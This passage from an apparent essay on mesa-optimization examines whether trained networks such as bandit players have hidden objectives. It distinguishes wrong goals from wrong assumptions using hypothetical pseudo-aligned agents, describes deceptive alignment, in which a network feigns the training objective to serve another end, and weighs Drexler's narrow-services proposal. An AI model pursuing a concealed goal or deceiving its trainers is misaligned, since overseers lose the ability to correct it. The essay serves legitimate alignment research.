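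The strongest evidence for search in the narrow sense comes from the study by von Oswald and colleagues, in which transformers appeared to fit a small regression model inside their activations. That procedure has an objective, the squared error on the examples in the context. But each layer computes its step with a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives, and in later tests, trained transformers departed from the textbook algorithms on unfamiliar data. Even if the account is right, the network is minimising a prediction error over a list of numbers, and it cannot lower that error by changing anything outside itself.

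### Search and control

Part of the dispute is about which systems count as optimizers. *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process and notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection. A selection process can examine many options and keep the best, like a chess program comparing moves before it makes one. A control process acts on the one situation it is in and corrects its course as it goes. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when the room is cold, without comparing possible futures. The essay treats both concepts as meaningful and doesn't reserve the word "optimization" for either.

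Applied to trained networks, this distinction gives mesa-search and mesa-control. The counter for opposite arms is a controller because it steers toward the better arm by reacting to each result. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* goes further and argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer does not require explicit search.

There is a good reason to widen the definition to include controllers, which can be sophisticated without searching. A robot hand that adjusts to a slippery cube may not use any search, yet it copes with conditions its developers never set manually. Search and control can also be hard to separate, because a large enough set of learned reactions can imitate the results of a search. A system that imitates search may be as dangerous in new situations as one that performs it.

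The wider definition makes the second step easy to accept, because almost any in-context learner is a mesa-optimizer if steering by feedback is enough. But it weakens the third step, which now needs a new defence. A searcher has an explicit objective that can differ from the training objective, while the counter has only a number and a threshold. Nothing in it ranks outcomes, so there may be no fact about what it would pursue if two things that always occurred together in training no longer did. Someone who uses the wide definition to show that bandit players are optimizers can't then use the narrow one to show that they have objectives.

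Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say in a note that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A controller could therefore have a coherent goal without using search, but someone would have to show that the network in question has one.

### A wrong assumption or a wrong goal

In the bandit experiments, an agent trained on opposite arms could settle on the worse arm when the arms were unrelated. The agent could be using every result to find reward, but with a rule that assumes the arms are opposites. This explanation is simpler than a preference for the worse arm over reward, which the behavior might suggest to an observer. The theory of meta-training predicts the same mistake in a perfectly trained agent whose objective is exactly the training objective, so the mistake is not evidence of a hidden goal.

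A trained agent can also learn the wrong goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trains in mazes where all the doors are red and gets a reward for reaching a door. In a new maze, the doors are blue and some other objects are red. An agent that goes to the blue doors has generalised as intended, but one that skilfully finds its way to the red objects has kept its abilities and is using them to pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this pseudo-alignment.

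Even the red-seeking agent might have a false belief, for instance that red things are what the reward follows. Another of their examples makes the difference easier to test. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that maximises presses and one that maximises light behave identically. Now suppose a tester cuts the wire and gives the agent time to see that the lamp stays dark:

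- If the agent stops pressing, its pressing depended on what it expected the lamp to do.
- If it goes on pressing and its internal forecast is still that the lamp will light, it has failed to update a belief.
- If it goes on pressing although its forecast is now correct, a goal attached to the button becomes a serious possibility, though a fixed habit could explain the pressing as well.

The tester could distinguish a goal from a habit by moving the button or blocking the path to it. An agent that pursued button presses would find a new way to reach the button, while one acting from habit would probably fail to reach it. Better information tends to correct a false belief, but it helps an agent with a wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

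The same method partly works on the bandit. When the arms are opposites, exactly one of them wins more than half the time, unless both win half the time. An agent that seeks any arm that wins more than half the time would therefore do as well in training as one that seeks the highest reward, as long as it also learned how the arms are related. A tester could tell these agents apart by pulling each arm ten times for the agent and putting the results in its memory. In the table's example, the left arm wins seven times and the right arm wins nine.

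| Assumption about the arms | Objective | Choice after seven wins in ten on the left | Choice after ten pulls of each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Highest reward | Left | Right |
| Unrelated | Any arm that pays more than half | Left | Stays on the left |
| Opposite | Any arm that pays more than half | Left | Right |

The agent in the first row switches to the right arm because that arm has had better results than the left. If it starts by treating every payoff probability as equally likely, it estimates the probability at 41% for the left arm and 59% for the right. The agent in the second row estimates 67% and 83%, and has no reason to switch because the left arm is already good enough. Switching arms is therefore evidence for a wrong assumption and against the explanation in the second row.

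The agent in the third row also moves. As long as it assumes the arms are opposites, it treats "the arm that pays more than half" and "the arm that pays most" as the same arm, so no sequence of payoffs can distinguish it from the agent in the first row. Training is also more likely to produce this agent than the one in the second row, because using the relation between the arms makes learning faster. Its different objective would matter only if something corrected its assumption. More training on unrelated arms might do that, but it might also change the objective.

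Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, which they call suboptimality alignment. They imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to reduce the amount of matter in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, but only until it learns otherwise. Improving such a system's knowledge makes its behaviour worse, and earlier tests of its behaviour would not reveal the problem.

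An agent's activations could provide evidence that its choices can't. After seven wins in ten on the left arm, an agent that assumes the two arms' win probabilities add up to 100% should forecast about a 33% chance of winning on the right, while one that treats the arms as unrelated should forecast 50%. Researchers could look for this forecast in the activations, change it, and see whether the choice follows, as they did with task vectors in the Markov-chain transformer. Finding an objective would be harder, because they would have to find a signal that ranks outcomes and stays the same when the forecasts change, then show that altering it redirects the agent's behaviour across many tasks. If the choices came from something like the counter, which uses a single number as both forecast and preference, there would be no separate signal to find.

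For some predictors, there is no difference between having the wrong objective and making a wrong assumption. When the rule behind a data stream drifts, one could say that least squares has the wrong objective, because it fits the whole past instead of predicting the next item, or that it has the right objective but wrongly assumes a fixed rule. With Gaussian noise, both descriptions lead to the same mathematics and the same remedy, which is to give recent data more weight.

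According to the toy model, more varied training makes a learned optimizer more likely, but it can also remove coincidences that let a wrong objective pass for the right one. If the doors had been red in some mazes and blue in others, an agent that sought red would have lost reward. In the version of Harlow's experiment by Wang and colleagues, the photographs changed from episode to episode, so no fixed preference for a picture could succeed and the network had to follow the reward. The network could still have learned to pursue the reward it was shown instead of the true payoff, because the two always agreed in training. Hubinger and colleagues also note that complex environments offer more proxies, and that pursuing a proxy can save a network from calculating what leads to the real objective. Adding tasks therefore helps most when the tasks distinguish the intended objective from its likely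 substitutes.

In deceptive alignment, the most extreme case they consider, a network models the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. The bandit experiments provide no evidence about this case because their networks received no information about training or about anyone who might change their weights.

### Narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI need not consist of agents with broad goals of their own. Developers could instead build many bounded services, including some that help develop new ones. Together, these services could provide any ability people want from a general agent, and agents would be one kind of product among others.

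Drexler's case against hidden goals begins with the argument that stronger optimization should remove abilities a task doesn't need, if developers limit the task in time and scope and penalize resource use and unwanted side effects. A system optimized for translating text, for example, won't also plan routes for vehicles. Developers can also restrict information. If a fact is missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, and the system can't infer it from them, its outputs won't contain it.

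Drexler's other main point is that goals of indefinite scope and duration give a system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI assume that almost any goal does. A highly capable system can work on a task that ends on Friday, and he thinks essentially all practical tasks can have such limits.

In-context learners contradict Drexler's statement that "a trained agent learns nothing by acting", which he makes when separating learning from action. A network trained to play bandits learns from every pull, even with its weights frozen. Elsewhere in his report, Drexler cites both bandit papers of 2016 as examples of reinforcement learning producing a learning algorithm rather than an agent, but the networks in those papers were both, since they learned while acting. He allows that one system can combine learning and action, so the examples don't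 defeat his position, but they do mean that freezing the weights is not enough to separate a service's work from its learning. An operator could still separate them by erasing the system's memory between jobs, since, as Drexler observes, digital systems keep memory separately.

Hubinger and colleagues partly agree with Drexler. They suggest that building many restricted services instead of one general system might make mesa-optimizers less likely. But they think one could still appear in the service that does the final job or in an intermediate service that develops other services. A mesa-optimizer in an intermediate service would be harder to contain, because a wrong objective there could affect everything that service builds.

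They also give a reason to doubt that training on a single narrow task is always safe. A network could solve one long maze by storing every turn. But a general path-finding method may take less space to describe than that list, so training that strongly favours short descriptions could produce a search procedure even if the network only ever saw one maze.

The bandit player shows that a narrow job doesn't prevent in-context learning or errors of generalisation. The player only pulls one of two levers, yet training on many bandits made it a learner and gave it an assumption that fails elsewhere. Its job does limit the damage, because it can only output "left" or "right" and its memory ends with the episode. Even with a strange objective, it could do no more than waste 100 pulls.

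These limits apply more to some real services than to others. A fraud scorer that must answer in a tenth of a second has little time to search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to make learned search less likely, but also to favour simple proxies in any optimizer that does arise. A scorer that relied on a proxy could reject honest customers, but could do little else through its outputs. A recommender has more influence because its outputs affect what people later want. It may also have to model human choices, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about people pursuing goals could reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own.

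Drexler's restrictions on training and information are hardest to apply when a company gives a narrow job to a general language model. Tan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to detect fraud, but its developer had already trained it on a variety of tasks that went far beyond payments. That training gave the model its knowledge and most of its abilities, and telling it to score transactions removed none of them. The company using such a model can still restrict what it reads and remembers and which actions it can take. To restrict what the model has learned, the company would have to train a smaller one for the job.
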